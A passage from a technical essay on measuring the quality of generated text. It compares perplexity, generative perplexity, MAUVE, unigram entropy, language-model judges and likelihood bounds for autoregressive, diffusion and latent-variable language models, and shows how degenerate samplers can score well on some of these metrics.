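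*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the perplexity check on eight models. It compared three steering methods with prompting, fine-tuning and no intervention, using 60 subjects. A separate 13-billion-parameter model computed the perplexities, and a larger one rated fluency from 0 to 2. The researchers also rated 1,200 continuations, and their fluency ratings agreed reasonably well with the larger model's.

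Across the 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Five examples show what went wrong:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
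| A statement about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| An ornate sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text scored best and a well-formed question scored worst. The question's score reflects both its oddness and its short length. It has so few tokens that a single surprising word, *carrot*, strongly affects the average.

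Perplexity and fluency can be related even when their correlation is zero. If fluency is highest at a moderate perplexity and lower on both sides, as the ratings from GPT-2 suggest, the rise before the peak and the fall after it can cancel out in the correlation. Measuring how far each method's perplexity was from that of human text might have revealed a relationship, but the researchers wanted measures that didn't require human text.

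The type-token ratio would give a perfect score to a list of unrelated words, and it tends to fall as texts get longer because common words recur. It probably worked well here because repetition was the main fault, but Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage. The fluency ratings are also weak evidence of coherence, because the judge was instructed to ignore how well the text fitted any broader context.

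### Human stories and model stories

A comparison by Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, puts perplexity beside several measures of coherence. People and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote stories about the same 60 sequences of film images. The researchers calculated five scores for each story:

- *Reference* is the average number of mentions per recurring entity, divided by the number of such entities.
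- *Variety of relations* is the number of different kinds of link between neighbouring segments, such as cause or time, divided by the number of links.
- *Topic change* is how often neighbouring segments have different topics.
- *Character persistence* is how continuously and widely the characters appear in the story.
- *Visual grounding* is how closely mentions of the characters match the images.

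Three of the models also served as scorers for perplexity. The model columns give the lowest and highest averages:

| Measure | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Variety of relations | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Topic change | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Character persistence | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Visual grounding | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 |
| Mean of the five | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 |
| Perplexity, scored by Qwen3-VL | 13.6 | 3.1–4.3 |
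| Perplexity, scored by Llama 4 Scout | 26.0 | 1.8–18.0 |
| Perplexity, scored by InternVL3 | 11.4 | 2.4–5.9 |

Human stories had the highest perplexity under every scorer and the highest combined coherence score. Lappin, who also worked on the comparison, concludes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) that human narrative is less predictable and more cohesive than model text.

The human stories averaged 76 words and the model stories 177, which complicates the comparison. Shorter texts tend to have higher perplexity, and they also mention fewer entities, which can raise the reference score. The researchers collected new stories with a longer prompt, and the human stories then averaged 165 words and the model stories 203. The perplexity of the human stories fell slightly but stayed above that of every model's stories under all three scorers, so length can't explain the whole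 gap.

The coherence gap was less stable. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's combined score was 0.46 and the human score was 0.48, but under two of the three scorers every model's perplexity was still less than half the human figure. So a large difference in perplexity can accompany a very small difference in measured coherence.

The five scores also may not all measure coherence. A story that changes topic more often isn't obviously more coherent, and no readers rated the stories. The scoring models may have been biased towards model-written stories, since each had generated some of them. The result is still strong evidence that the lower perplexity of model stories doesn't mean they are more coherent than human ones.

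### Where perplexity still detects bad text

Perplexity can still help judge individual texts. It works better when the texts weren't produced by searching for probable text and are similar in length and style. Lappin describes experiments by Hyewon Jang and colleagues (2026), who damaged some sentences by machine translation and asked people to rate how natural each sentence was. Log probabilities adjusted for length correlated with the ratings at 0.72 to 0.79.

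Earlier work by Jey Han Lau and colleagues corrected for rare words as well as length, using a score called SLOR:

SLOR = [ln P(sentence) − ln P_unigram(sentence)] / number of tokens

SLOR subtracts the unigram term, which reflects only how common each word is, so a good sentence doesn't score badly just because it contains a rarer word like "carrot". But SLOR would not correct for loops and might even favour them, since repetition makes a rare word highly predictable. These studies also used ratings of single sentences, so they tell us more about fluency than about coherence between sentences.

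The evidence from whole stories is weaker. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected readers' ratings of 100 human stories and 100 model-written ones for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. Stories with lower perplexity got slightly higher ratings for effectiveness (a correlation of −0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). Readers also rated the model stories higher for elaboration. If the model stories had lower perplexity, as model stories did in the study by Ilinykh and colleagues, part of the correlation with elaboration comes from whether a person or a model wrote the story.

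Extremely high perplexity is a better warning of incoherence. The gibberish about the phone menu had more than 100 times the perplexity of the reasonable continuation, although both had the same opening and were exactly 30 tokens long. The warning is reliable only when the texts being compared have a similar style. Macocco and colleagues describe fluent texts with high perplexity, including one that compares the sound of fabric to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

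### Reading a low continuation perplexity

Suppose a model's continuations have a perplexity of 4 under a separate scorer, while human continuations of the same openings have a perplexity of 12. We can't tell from these figures alone why the model's perplexity is lower. The model may be looping, its continuations may be longer, or it may be writing plain sentences, like those about vitamin A, or the fluent, predictable prose that current models tend to produce.

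Cutting every continuation to the same number of tokens removes the difference in length. Counting repeated phrases in both the model's texts and the human texts then shows whether loops explain the low perplexity. If they do, the low perplexity is a sign of failure. If repetition is no more common than in the human texts, the model's text is more predictable than human writing, but it could be more or less coherent. Readers would have to judge coherence, and they would need to see several continuations from the same model, because scoring each text separately can't show whether the model writes nearly the same thing every time.

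## Scoring generated text with another model

Scoring texts one at a time is standard practice for diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of masked or noisy tokens and refine many of them in parallel. Developers usually can't compute exact held-out perplexity for these models, so they generate texts with the model and report their generative perplexity, most often scored by GPT-2 Large.

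### Why developers turned to GPT-2

Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023) introduced SEDD in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* and compared its unprompted 1,024-token texts with GPT-2's. They used generative perplexity, which needs only the texts and a model to score them, because most existing metrics were meant for continuations of a given opening. SEDD matched GPT-2's score with 1/32 as many passes through the network. They also warned that anyone could "hack" the metric by making sampling favour probable tokens, and compared only samples generated without such adjustments.

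GPT-2 was a convenient scorer because it can score a text in a single pass and because, as Pynadath and colleagues point out, small diffusion models usually train on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2. It can also score text from models with different tokenizers, since the evaluator splits the finished text again with GPT-2's tokenizer. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) describes this procedure and calls the score a proxy for fluency and coherence. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) explains that the score assumes the scorer's distribution is approximately the true distribution of text.

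### The reversed formula

Even a perfect scorer would not make generative perplexity a good measure of a model. Let p be the distribution of human text, q the model under test and s the scorer, and let every text have n tokens. Then

held-out perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ p(x) ln q(x)]

generative perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ q(x) ln s(x)]

The first averages over human text, and the model under test supplies the probabilities. The second averages over the model's own text, and the scorer supplies the probabilities. Human text doesn't appear in the second formula at all. As before, each sum splits into an entropy and a KL divergence:

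−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

−Σ q(x) ln s(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖s)

No model can change H(p), the entropy of the data. But a model can reduce H(q), the entropy of its own output, by generating less varied text, which can lower its generative perplexity.

The KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in held-out perplexity. Suppose a model generates half of all possible human texts in the right proportions and never generates the other half. Its held-out perplexity is infinite because it gives the missing texts zero probability. But if the two halves are equally predictable to the scorer, its generative perplexity is the same as a perfect model's.

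The best possible strategy is to write a single text. Let x\* be the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so

−Σ q(x) ln s(x) ≥ −ln s(x\*)

and a model that always writes x\* reaches this minimum. In the language of colours, a model that matches the scorer exactly scores 1.89, and one that always writes *red* scores 1.25. One that does each half the time scores 1.54, so every step from a perfect match towards total collapse improves the score.

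### Four samplers without training

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built four programs that produce incoherent text without any training. Their generative perplexities on the OpenWebText benchmark, with 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens each, were:

| Sampler | What it writes | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | The same 400 common tokens, in the same order, over and over | 19.6 |
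| Mirror | 512 random tokens from the 5,000 most common, then the same 512 again | 40.8 |
| Phrase bank | Random phrases from a bank of 5,000 | 60.7 |
| Top-k | Independent random tokens from the 64 most common | 99.9 |

Real text scored 17.1 and an autoregressive baseline scored 35.3. Eleven trained diffusion models and their relatives scored between 19.3 and 110.5, and only one beat the periodic sampler.

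The periodic sampler gets a low perplexity because GPT-2 can predict each repeat once it has seen the first cycle. A perplexity of 19.6 over 1,024 tokens corresponds to a total loss of about 3,050 nats. If the repeats add almost no loss, the first 400 tokens average about 7.6 nats each, which is a perplexity of about 2,000. GPT-2 therefore assigns the word list a very low probability, but the repeats lower the average loss.

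Franca and Tong set the cycle length at 400 tokens before running the benchmark. Other cycle lengths lowered perplexity to between 4.7 and 7.1, far below that of real text. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a 64-token cycle had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

### Comparing collections with MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that exposes this kind of collapse by comparing a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. A language model first represents each text by a hidden state, typically the one at the last token. A clustering algorithm then groups all the texts, human and generated, by the similarity of their hidden states. The fraction of human texts that falls into each group gives a distribution P, and the fraction of generated texts gives a distribution Q.

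The model can make two kinds of error: writing texts that people wouldn't write, and failing to write texts that they would. KL(Q‖P) measures the first and KL(P‖Q) the second, but either can be infinite if a group contains texts from only one collection. MAUVE avoids this by comparing P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, it plots the point

(exp[−c KL(Q‖R)], exp[−c KL(P‖R)])

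where c is a scaling constant, set to 5 in Franca and Tong's study. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

Suppose human texts fall evenly into 100 groups and a sampler repeats one text, so all its output falls into one group. At λ = 1/2, the two divergences are 0.68 and 0.65 nats, which puts the point at about (0.03, 0.04). Identical distributions would give (1, 1).

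All four untrained samplers scored 0.010 or less on MAUVE for OpenWebText, while the trained models scored 0.307 to 0.925. The two groups were less clearly separated on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the diffusion model LangFlow scored 0.009 and the untrained samplers scored 0.004.

MAUVE scores also depend on how many texts are compared. With 128 texts per side instead of 1,024, every system scored higher, and Duo ranked fourth instead of eighth. The choice of language model that supplies the hidden states matters even more. Franca and Tong found that four formulas for the distance between collections ranked the systems almost identically as long as the hidden states came from the same model. Changing that model moved one system from second place to ninth.

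For coherence, the more important weakness is that MAUVE can miss changes in order. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, edited 128-token passages of real web text and compared the results with unedited passages:

| Edit | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.960 |
| Four blocks of text reordered | 49.6 | 0.954 |
| 13 tokens in the middle replaced from another text | 44.2 | 0.958 |
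| Spaces doubled | 14.3 | 0.073 |

Reordering nearly doubled generative perplexity but barely changed MAUVE. Doubling the spaces, which preserves the meaning, sharply lowered MAUVE and improved generative perplexity.

Earlier studies disagree about this weakness. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that MAUVE with GPT-2's hidden states misses switched sentences and truncated texts. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) reports that MAUVE's groups respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes, nearly the reverse of the table's results. Differences in the source of the hidden states and in the exact edits probably explain much of the disagreement. A high MAUVE score is therefore good evidence that a model hasn't collapsed, but much weaker evidence that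 its sentences are in a sensible order.

### Language-model judges and human readers

Language models can also judge which of two texts is better. Franca and Tong had four models compare pairs of full-length texts, with the sources hidden, on readability, coherence, naturalness and overall quality. They gave each model every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, in which a 400-point lead implies ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

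Nine people also compared pairs of texts. They saw only the first 35 words of each text and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skipped the pair. The analysis covers 300 comparisons among the 12 trained models and real text. It leaves out the untrained samplers because their text was obviously incoherent.

The table shows some of the results, with ratings from the most decisive judge, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. "Overlap" is Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the texts from one source share. It is 1 if all the texts are identical.

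| Source | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Overlap | Nemotron rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 2553 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.307 | 0.545 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Periodic sampler | 19.6 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 679 | not tested |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.896 | 0.051 | 2026 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.862 | 0.077 | 1817 | 1628 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 0.925 | 0.047 | 1681 | 1511 |
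| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.818 | 0.049 | 1527 | 1552 |
| Duo | 90.8 | 0.609 | 0.044 | 1447 | 1451 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.827 | 0.044 | 1505 | 1406 |

Three of the four judges rated every untrained sampler below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts as bad, and its ratings were erratic. A language-model judge is therefore useful only if it can tell weak texts apart.

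Among the 12 trained models, the rank correlation between generative perplexity and Nemotron's ratings was 0.90, compared with 0.46 when the untrained samplers were included. Nemotron's ratings of the trained models had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. The figure for generative perplexity, calculated from the published results, is 0.66. On this evidence, Nemotron predicted people's preferences among trained models no better than GPT-2's perplexity did. CoBit-M accounts for much of the disagreement between perplexity and people. It had the lowest perplexity of the 12 and the third-best Nemotron rating, but only the ninth-best human rating. Without it, the correlation between generative perplexity and the human ratings rises to 0.89.

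The human study provides little evidence about coherence across a whole text. People judged only the first 35 words, so a contradiction in the third paragraph couldn't affect their ratings. They rated the openings from two of the models above real text. Each source appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons, so the standard error of its win rate is about 7 percentage points. ELF-M's lead over real text implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons between the two, which is too close to 50% to establish a preference.

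Neither kind of judge saw more than two texts at a time. CoBit-M's high overlap shows that its texts resembled one another, and it had the worst average rank of the trained models on six measures of distance from human text. Nemotron's third place for CoBit-M may be right about the individual texts, but it doesn't reflect their lack of variety.

### The unigram entropy safeguard

Developers often report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity to guard against repetitive text. If a text has L tokens and token k occurs Lₖ times, then

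unigram entropy = −Σ (Lₖ/L) ln(Lₖ/L)

The entropy of a text's token frequencies is zero if the text repeats a single token and 6.93 nats if it contains 1,024 tokens that are all different. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change it. Pynadath and colleagues found that most OpenWebText documents have an entropy between 5.2 and 5.7, with a mean of 5.43.

The practice spread after Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, found a rounding problem in the samplers of earlier diffusion models, including SEDD. The 32-bit random numbers these samplers used to choose tokens were too coarse, so very improbable tokens were selected too rarely. As with a lower temperature, samples that were supposed to be unadjusted favoured probable tokens.

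Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) measured the effect on MDLM in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*. With 1,024 steps, switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers lowered generative perplexity from 107.1 to 42.5, while unigram entropy fell only from 5.63 to 5.33. Precision may also explain why two recent benchmarks disagree about MDLM. Franca and Tong report a perplexity of 110.5 at an entropy of 5.64, while Jiang and colleagues report 42.3 at 5.28.

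Unigram entropy is low for a text that keeps repeating a few words, but because it is computed separately for each text, it can't show that a model keeps writing the same varied text. The periodic sampler has a unigram entropy of 5.93, the highest in Franca and Tong's benchmark, although all its texts are identical.

Two recent proofs show that the problem isn't limited to unusual samplers. Every possible text can be plotted as a point, with its average log loss on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. A model's two scores are weighted averages of the points for the texts it writes, so they must lie within the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points. The best trade-offs between low loss and high entropy lie on the outline, which consists of straight lines between pairs of points. Amin and colleagues conclude that a model can achieve any optimal trade-off by writing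 at most two different texts. This holds for any two scores calculated separately for each text, so a better scoring model wouldn't help.

Jiang and colleagues prove a related result about scores that aren't optimal. Any point inside the band lies in a triangle whose corners are three of the texts. If all texts have the same length, a model can therefore reproduce the exact scores of any other model by writing at most three texts in the right proportions. For example:

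| Text | How often the model writes it | Average log loss | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Second | 30% | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Third | 20% | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Average | | 2.8 | 5.43 |

The average loss corresponds to a perplexity of 16.4. Both scores are close to those of real web text, but the model generates only three different texts. More samples would make the two averages more precise but would not reveal this lack of variety.

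Jiang and colleagues also built damaged collections from real OpenWebText passages and scored them with generative perplexity, unigram entropy, MAUVE and their own Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD). Like MAUVE, KTD compares a model's hidden states on two collections, but it is close to zero when the collections match.

| Collection of 1,024 texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE | KTD |
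|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.9 | 5.44 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.4 | 5.74 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.5 | 5.24 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| A different passage in each text, repeated | 4.6 | 5.26 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.4 | 5.58 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| A mixture of repetitive and joined texts | 11.4 | 5.44 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

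Every damaged collection has a lower generative perplexity than real text and a unigram entropy within or just above the usual range. In the mixture, the low entropy of the repetitive texts and the high entropy of the joined ones cancel almost exactly.

The joined passages are the most relevant to coherence. One text moves from Android programming to American football without a transition. The researchers took these passages from the 5% of documents that were easiest for GPT-2 to predict, which lowered perplexity by more than the bad joins raised it. In a similar experiment with randomly chosen passages, the bad joins raised generative perplexity to 22.2, against 15.1 for real text.

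A better model can also score worse on unigram entropy. Amin and colleagues compared MDLM sampled at a temperature of 0.9 with 32-bit numbers to MDLM sampled at the standard settings. They used GroupEval, in which a language model reads eight texts from the same source, rates the quality of each and sorts them by content. The diversity score is 0 if all eight are about the same thing, 3.3 if they split evenly into two kinds and 10 if they are all different. With 256 steps, the adjusted settings lowered unigram entropy from 5.66 to 5.13, but raised the quality score from 4.92 to 5.99 and the diversity score from 8.67 to 9.02. The texts used a narrower range of words but covered a slightly wider range of content.

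### Comparing curves instead of points

Pynadath and colleagues accept that generative perplexity and unigram entropy can mislead when each model has only one pair of scores. Rearranging the identity for generative perplexity gives

KL(q‖s) = n × ln(generative perplexity) − H(q)

If the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the divergence between the model's distribution and the scorer's stays the same, generative perplexity falls by 26%. In their experiments, small changes in temperature changed the ranking of three diffusion models, although all the unigram entropies looked reasonable.

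One way to compare models is to sample each at a range of temperatures and plot generative perplexity against entropy. The resulting curve is called a generative frontier, and it lets an evaluator compare models at the same entropy or the same perplexity. If two models have equal generative perplexity, the one with higher entropy has the smaller KL divergence from the scorer. A model with lower perplexity at every entropy is closer to the scorer throughout.

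Which model does best can depend on where the curves are compared. Duo had the lowest generative perplexity of the three at the typical unigram entropy of human text, but another diffusion model, CANDI, did better at the perplexity of human text, about 17. The method also showed almost no difference between models trained for 50,000 steps and those trained for a million. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge that generative perplexity may not detect improvements from the extra training.

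The method depends on three assumptions:

- The scorer is a good substitute for the distribution of human text.
- Generative perplexity ranks models correctly by their expected loss under the scorer.
- Unigram entropy ranks models correctly by H(q), the entropy of whole texts.

Satisfying the second assumption mostly requires collecting enough samples. The first is more doubtful for a model as old as GPT-2, and *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* suggests that Google's Gemma 2 9B is a better substitute. The third has the most serious problem.

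### Does unigram entropy track variety between texts?

Pynadath and colleagues defend the third assumption by first treating the unigram entropy of a text as an approximation to the average entropy at each position, which measures how much the token at that position varies from one text to another. They then note that the sum of the entropies at all positions is an upper limit on the entropy of whole texts, and conclude that lower unigram entropy means lower entropy for whole texts.

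Neither step justifies the conclusion. Variety within a text is different from variety between texts at the same position, and a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower value. Three tiny generators, each writing three-word texts in the language of colours, make this clear:

| What the generator writes | Average unigram entropy | Entropy at each position | Entropy of whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
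| Always *red green blue* | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| One random colour, three times | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Three independent random colours | 0.67 | 1.10 | 3.30 |

The generator with no variety between texts has the highest unigram entropy.

The assumption can also fail for trained models, although they don't behave like these generators. CoBit-M, a trained model, has a unigram entropy of 5.39, which is close to Duo's 5.43 and inside the narrow range that Pynadath and colleagues recommend for comparisons. CoBit-M's perplexity of 19.3 looks far better than Duo's 90.8, but its texts overlap about 12 times as much as Duo's, and its MAUVE score is about half as high. Although this compares only one point on each model's curve, it shows that similar unigram entropy doesn't guarantee similar variety between texts.

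A frontier is more reliable for comparing versions of one model, or similar models that show no sign of collapse. A temperature sweep is still better than a single pair of scores, because it shows whether an apparent advantage comes from the sampling settings.

Pynadath and colleagues say that their method would also work with a better estimate of H(q), but a sample of texts can't provide one without strong assumptions. If all 1,024 texts in a sample are different, a simple estimate from their frequencies gives ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write thousands of texts or billions. Franca and Tong tried dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of the average entropy at each position, which an evaluator can estimate. This removed the periodic sampler's advantage, but the mirror sampler then beat every trained diffusion model. The second half of each mirror sampler text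 copies the first, so the texts have only half the entropy you would get by adding up the entropies at each position.

### Choosing a set of metrics

The four recent proposals divide the work differently:

| Proposal | Quality of each text | Variety between texts | Distance from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pynadath and colleagues | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy at several temperatures | Inferred from the other two |
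| Franca and Tong | Language-model judge comparing pairs | Entropy at each position | MAUVE and three other measures |
| Jiang and colleagues | Generative perplexity, with checks for repetition and invalid text | Rates of exact and near duplicates | KTD |
| Amin and colleagues | Language-model judge rating each text | The same judge sorting texts by content | Not measured |

Entropy at each position takes little compute to calculate and can detect a model that writes only two or three texts, since with at most three texts it can't exceed 1.10 nats at any position. It would not detect a model that tells the same story in different words, which a judge sorting texts by content might notice. But GroupEval still lacks a comprehensive check against human judgements.

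Measures of distance can miss rare failures. Jiang and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of a model's texts are faulty and the rest match human writing, the squared distance underlying KTD is ε² times what it would be if all were faulty. If one text in a hundred is faulty, the squared distance is therefore only one ten-thousandth of that value. Another measure that Franca and Tong recommend predicts text from at most two and a half bytes of context, which is enough to detect misspellings and unusual letter sequences but not incoherence.

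A language-model judge is the most direct of these options for measuring coherence, because it is told to rate coherence and can read the whole text. It needs to be used alongside a check on variety, and its ratings need to be compared with those of people who have read more than 35 words of a text. Franca and Tong's advice to prefer a judge to generative perplexity is well supported when a model may be producing degenerate text, but their human study doesn't show the same advantage among ordinary trained models.

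A higher perplexity from the scorer doesn't always mean worse writing. Amin and colleagues compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a faster model trained to imitate a slower one. Two scorers gave DiDi-Instruct perplexities 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's. GroupEval's default judge rated MDLM more diverse in all eight comparisons and higher in quality in seven, with a tie in the other. DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences, which lowers perplexity and can leave unigram entropy high.

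### What generative perplexity is still good for

Generative perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it responds to some faults that MAUVE does not detect, such as reordered blocks of text. It is most useful for comparing trained models when their outputs have the same length and have passed checks for repetition and duplication. A score far above that of human text is then a good reason to look for broken grammar, bad joins or misplaced passages.

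Generative perplexity can also help a developer find faults in a sampler. If it drops suddenly after a code change while the model's weights stay the same, the cause lies in the sampling, as with the 32-bit random numbers. The drop doesn't show whether the writing has improved, so someone has to read the texts.

As with continuation perplexity, the target should be the score of human text under the same scorer and settings, not the lowest possible score.

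## Models that do not predict text from left to right

A left-to-right model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so one pass through a text gives an exact perplexity. Other kinds of model usually can't compute the probability of a text exactly, so their developers report different quantities. Some of these are also called perplexity and are easy to mistake for the ordinary kind.

### Models with hidden variables

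A latent-variable model draws random values for hidden variables, then generates a text that depends on them. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2016) introduced such a model in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* because a standard recurrent network writes one word at a time without explicitly representing the whole sentence. They hoped that the hidden variables would capture properties such as style and topic. Schmidt and Hofmann later built a model that doesn't feed its own words back in as it writes. They argued that such feedback obscures a principle of generation, which is to commit to global information and forget local nuances. If hidden variables held a plan for the whole text, they might make it more coherent.

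Such a model has two parts. The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each setting z of the hidden variables, and the decoder, p(x|z), gives the probability of a text x once z is known. The probability of the text is an average over every possible setting:

P(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z)

With dozens of continuous hidden variables per token, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Developers therefore train a third part, the encoder, which takes the text as input and outputs a distribution q(z|x), an estimate of which settings could have produced the text. A model with an encoder and a decoder trained together in this way is called a variational autoencoder (VAE).

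The encoder makes it possible to calculate a limit on ln P(x). By the definition of conditional probability, P(x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(z|x) for every z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting ln q(z|x), and averaging over settings drawn from the encoder gives

ln P(x) = average of ln p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) + KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x))

The last term compares the encoder's guess with the correct distribution of z given the text. We can't usually compute it, but a KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower limit:

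ln P(x) ≥ average of ln p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

The likelihood bound, also called the evidence lower bound or ELBO, has two terms. The first is the reconstruction score, which measures how well the decoder can recover the text from the hidden variables. The second is the KL term, which measures how far the encoder moves the hidden variables from the prior to suit a given text. Reversing the signs turns the bound into an upper limit on log loss, and therefore on perplexity.

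A toy model shows how the terms trade off. It has one hidden variable, the topic, which is weather or football with equal probability. A certain short text has a probability of 0.01 if the topic is weather and 0.0001 if it is football. Its exact probability is 0.00505, for a log loss of 5.29 nats. The table shows what happens with four different encoders:

| Encoder's probability for weather | Reconstruction loss | KL cost | Upper limit on log loss | Gap to the exact loss |
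|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 6.91 | 1.62 |
| 0.80 | 5.53 | 0.19 | 5.72 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 4.65 | 0.64 | 5.29 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 5.30 | 0.01 |

The same model generates the text in every row. The last encoder has the lowest reconstruction loss, but not the lowest total.

### Why reconstruction alone is not a perplexity

The exponential of the reconstruction loss per token looks like a perplexity, but the encoder has already read the text that the decoder is scored on. The number therefore measures how well the model can rebuild a text from a description of it, which is easy if the description is detailed enough.

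In the extreme case, the hidden variables store the text itself. Suppose z is a list of n tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the prior gives every list the same probability, and the decoder copies the list out. For any text of n tokens, the encoder picks the matching list and the decoder reproduces it, so the reconstruction perplexity is 1. The KL term is ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats per token, which equals the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. The model with the copying decoder produces random tokens when it generates its own text.

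A language model's probabilities for all possible texts of a given length can't add up to more than 1. The copying model's reconstruction score breaks this limit because it gives every text a probability of 1, so the sum is the number of possible texts. A left-to-right model has to divide its probability among those texts, which is why its perplexity is so much higher. Adding the KL term to the copying model's reconstruction loss brings the sum back to at most 1.

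A VAE's decoder can predict from left to right while also using the hidden variables. Such a decoder often learns not to use the hidden variables. The KL term can then fall to zero, and the reconstruction perplexity becomes an ordinary left-to-right perplexity. If a decoder instead generates all its tokens in parallel, the hidden variables have to carry everything that connects one word with the next, so leaving out the KL term changes the perplexity far more.

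### Bounds that differ in tightness

Even when it includes the KL term, the bound is only an upper limit on perplexity, so it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has a true loss of 3.0 nats per token and a gap of 0.1 between the bound and the true loss, while model B has a true loss of 2.8 and a gap of 0.5. Their developers would report perplexities of at most 22.2 for A and 27.1 for B, but the true values are 20.1 and 16.4. As Pynadath and colleagues point out, the gap depends on both the model's hidden variables and the family of distributions available for approximating them, and it is generally impossible to compute.

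If the upper bound on a latent-variable model's perplexity is below a left-to-right model's exact perplexity on the same text and tokens, the latent-variable model predicts the text better. If the bound is higher, the comparison does not show which model predicts the text better.

Diffusion language models also give only a bound on perplexity. Their hidden variables are corrupted copies of the text. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens replaced by a mask, and a uniform one learns to restore tokens replaced by random tokens. The bound combines predictions from many levels of corruption. The loss at a single level is not a perplexity of the text, because a model that fills in one masked token in ten can use the other nine, including those that come later.

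One model can also have several valid bounds. Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2026), in *BlockGen*, describe a model that generates text in blocks of tokens and mixes the probabilities from several block sizes. With block size 1, it is an ordinary left-to-right model. Let Eᵢ be the exact log probability of a text under block size i, or a lower bound on it, and let γᵢ be the weight of that block size. Two bounds on the mixture are

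ln P(x) ≥ ln Σ γᵢ exp(Eᵢ) ≥ Σ γᵢ Eᵢ

Suppose a 40-token text has E = −100 with one block size and −110 with another, and the weights are equal. The tighter bound is −100.7, which gives a perplexity of at most 12.4. The looser bound is −105, which gives at most 13.8. Deschenaux and Gulcehre train on the looser bound because it takes less computation, and report the tighter one. A researcher who compared one model's training bound with another's evaluation bound could mistake this difference for an improvement in the model.

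Ranking models by perplexity may also fail to reflect what they can do. Deschenaux and Gulcehre cite work in which uniform diffusion models matched or outperformed masked ones on practical tasks, despite having higher perplexity. They therefore relied mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. With the standard sampler and blocks of 16 tokens, the uniform model was more accurate than the masked one, especially when generating text in few steps. With a sampler that uses the model's own left-to-right predictions to find and replace unlikely tokens, the masked model was slightly more accurate when many steps were used. A likelihood bound can't predict this reversal because it doesn't depend on the sampler.

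### A latent model with a perplexity of 3

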